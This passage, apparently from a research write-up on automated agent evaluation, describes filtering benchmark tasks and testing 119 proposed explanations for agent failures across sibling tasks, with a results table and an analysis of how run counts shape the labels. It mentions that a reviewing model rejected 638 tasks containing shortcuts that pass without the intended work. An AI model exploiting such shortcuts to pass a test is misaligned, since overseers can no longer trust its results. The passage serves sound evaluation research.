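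Every task must have a reference solution that passes, which rules out impossible tests, and an agent that does nothing must fail. A separate reviewing model rejected another 638 candidate tasks that had passed these checks. It most often found a shortcut that would have earned a pass without the intended work.

The researchers tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses, and the system proposed 239 explanations for failures. It had the budget to test 119 of them:

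| Result | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | The error recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings | 20 |
| Weak | It recurs in some of them, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | It recurs in none of three or more siblings | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

For about half of the explanations with enough siblings, the failure did not recur in any sibling. Some of these failures may have depended on the original task, but the proposed cause may also have been wrong, in which case the siblings preserved the wrong condition.

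Chance can produce the same result. The agent gets three attempts at each sibling, and an error counts if it occurs at least once. If an error occurs in 10 per cent of runs on every sibling, there is a 39 per cent chance that it never appears in nine runs, three on each of three siblings, and the system would then label a general weakness as task-specific. If the error occurs in 30 per cent of runs, that chance falls to 4 per cent, and the system labels it "agent behaviour" 73 per cent of the time. With one attempt per sibling, that figure would be 22 per cent. The labels therefore depend on the number of runs, as counts of failing inputs do.
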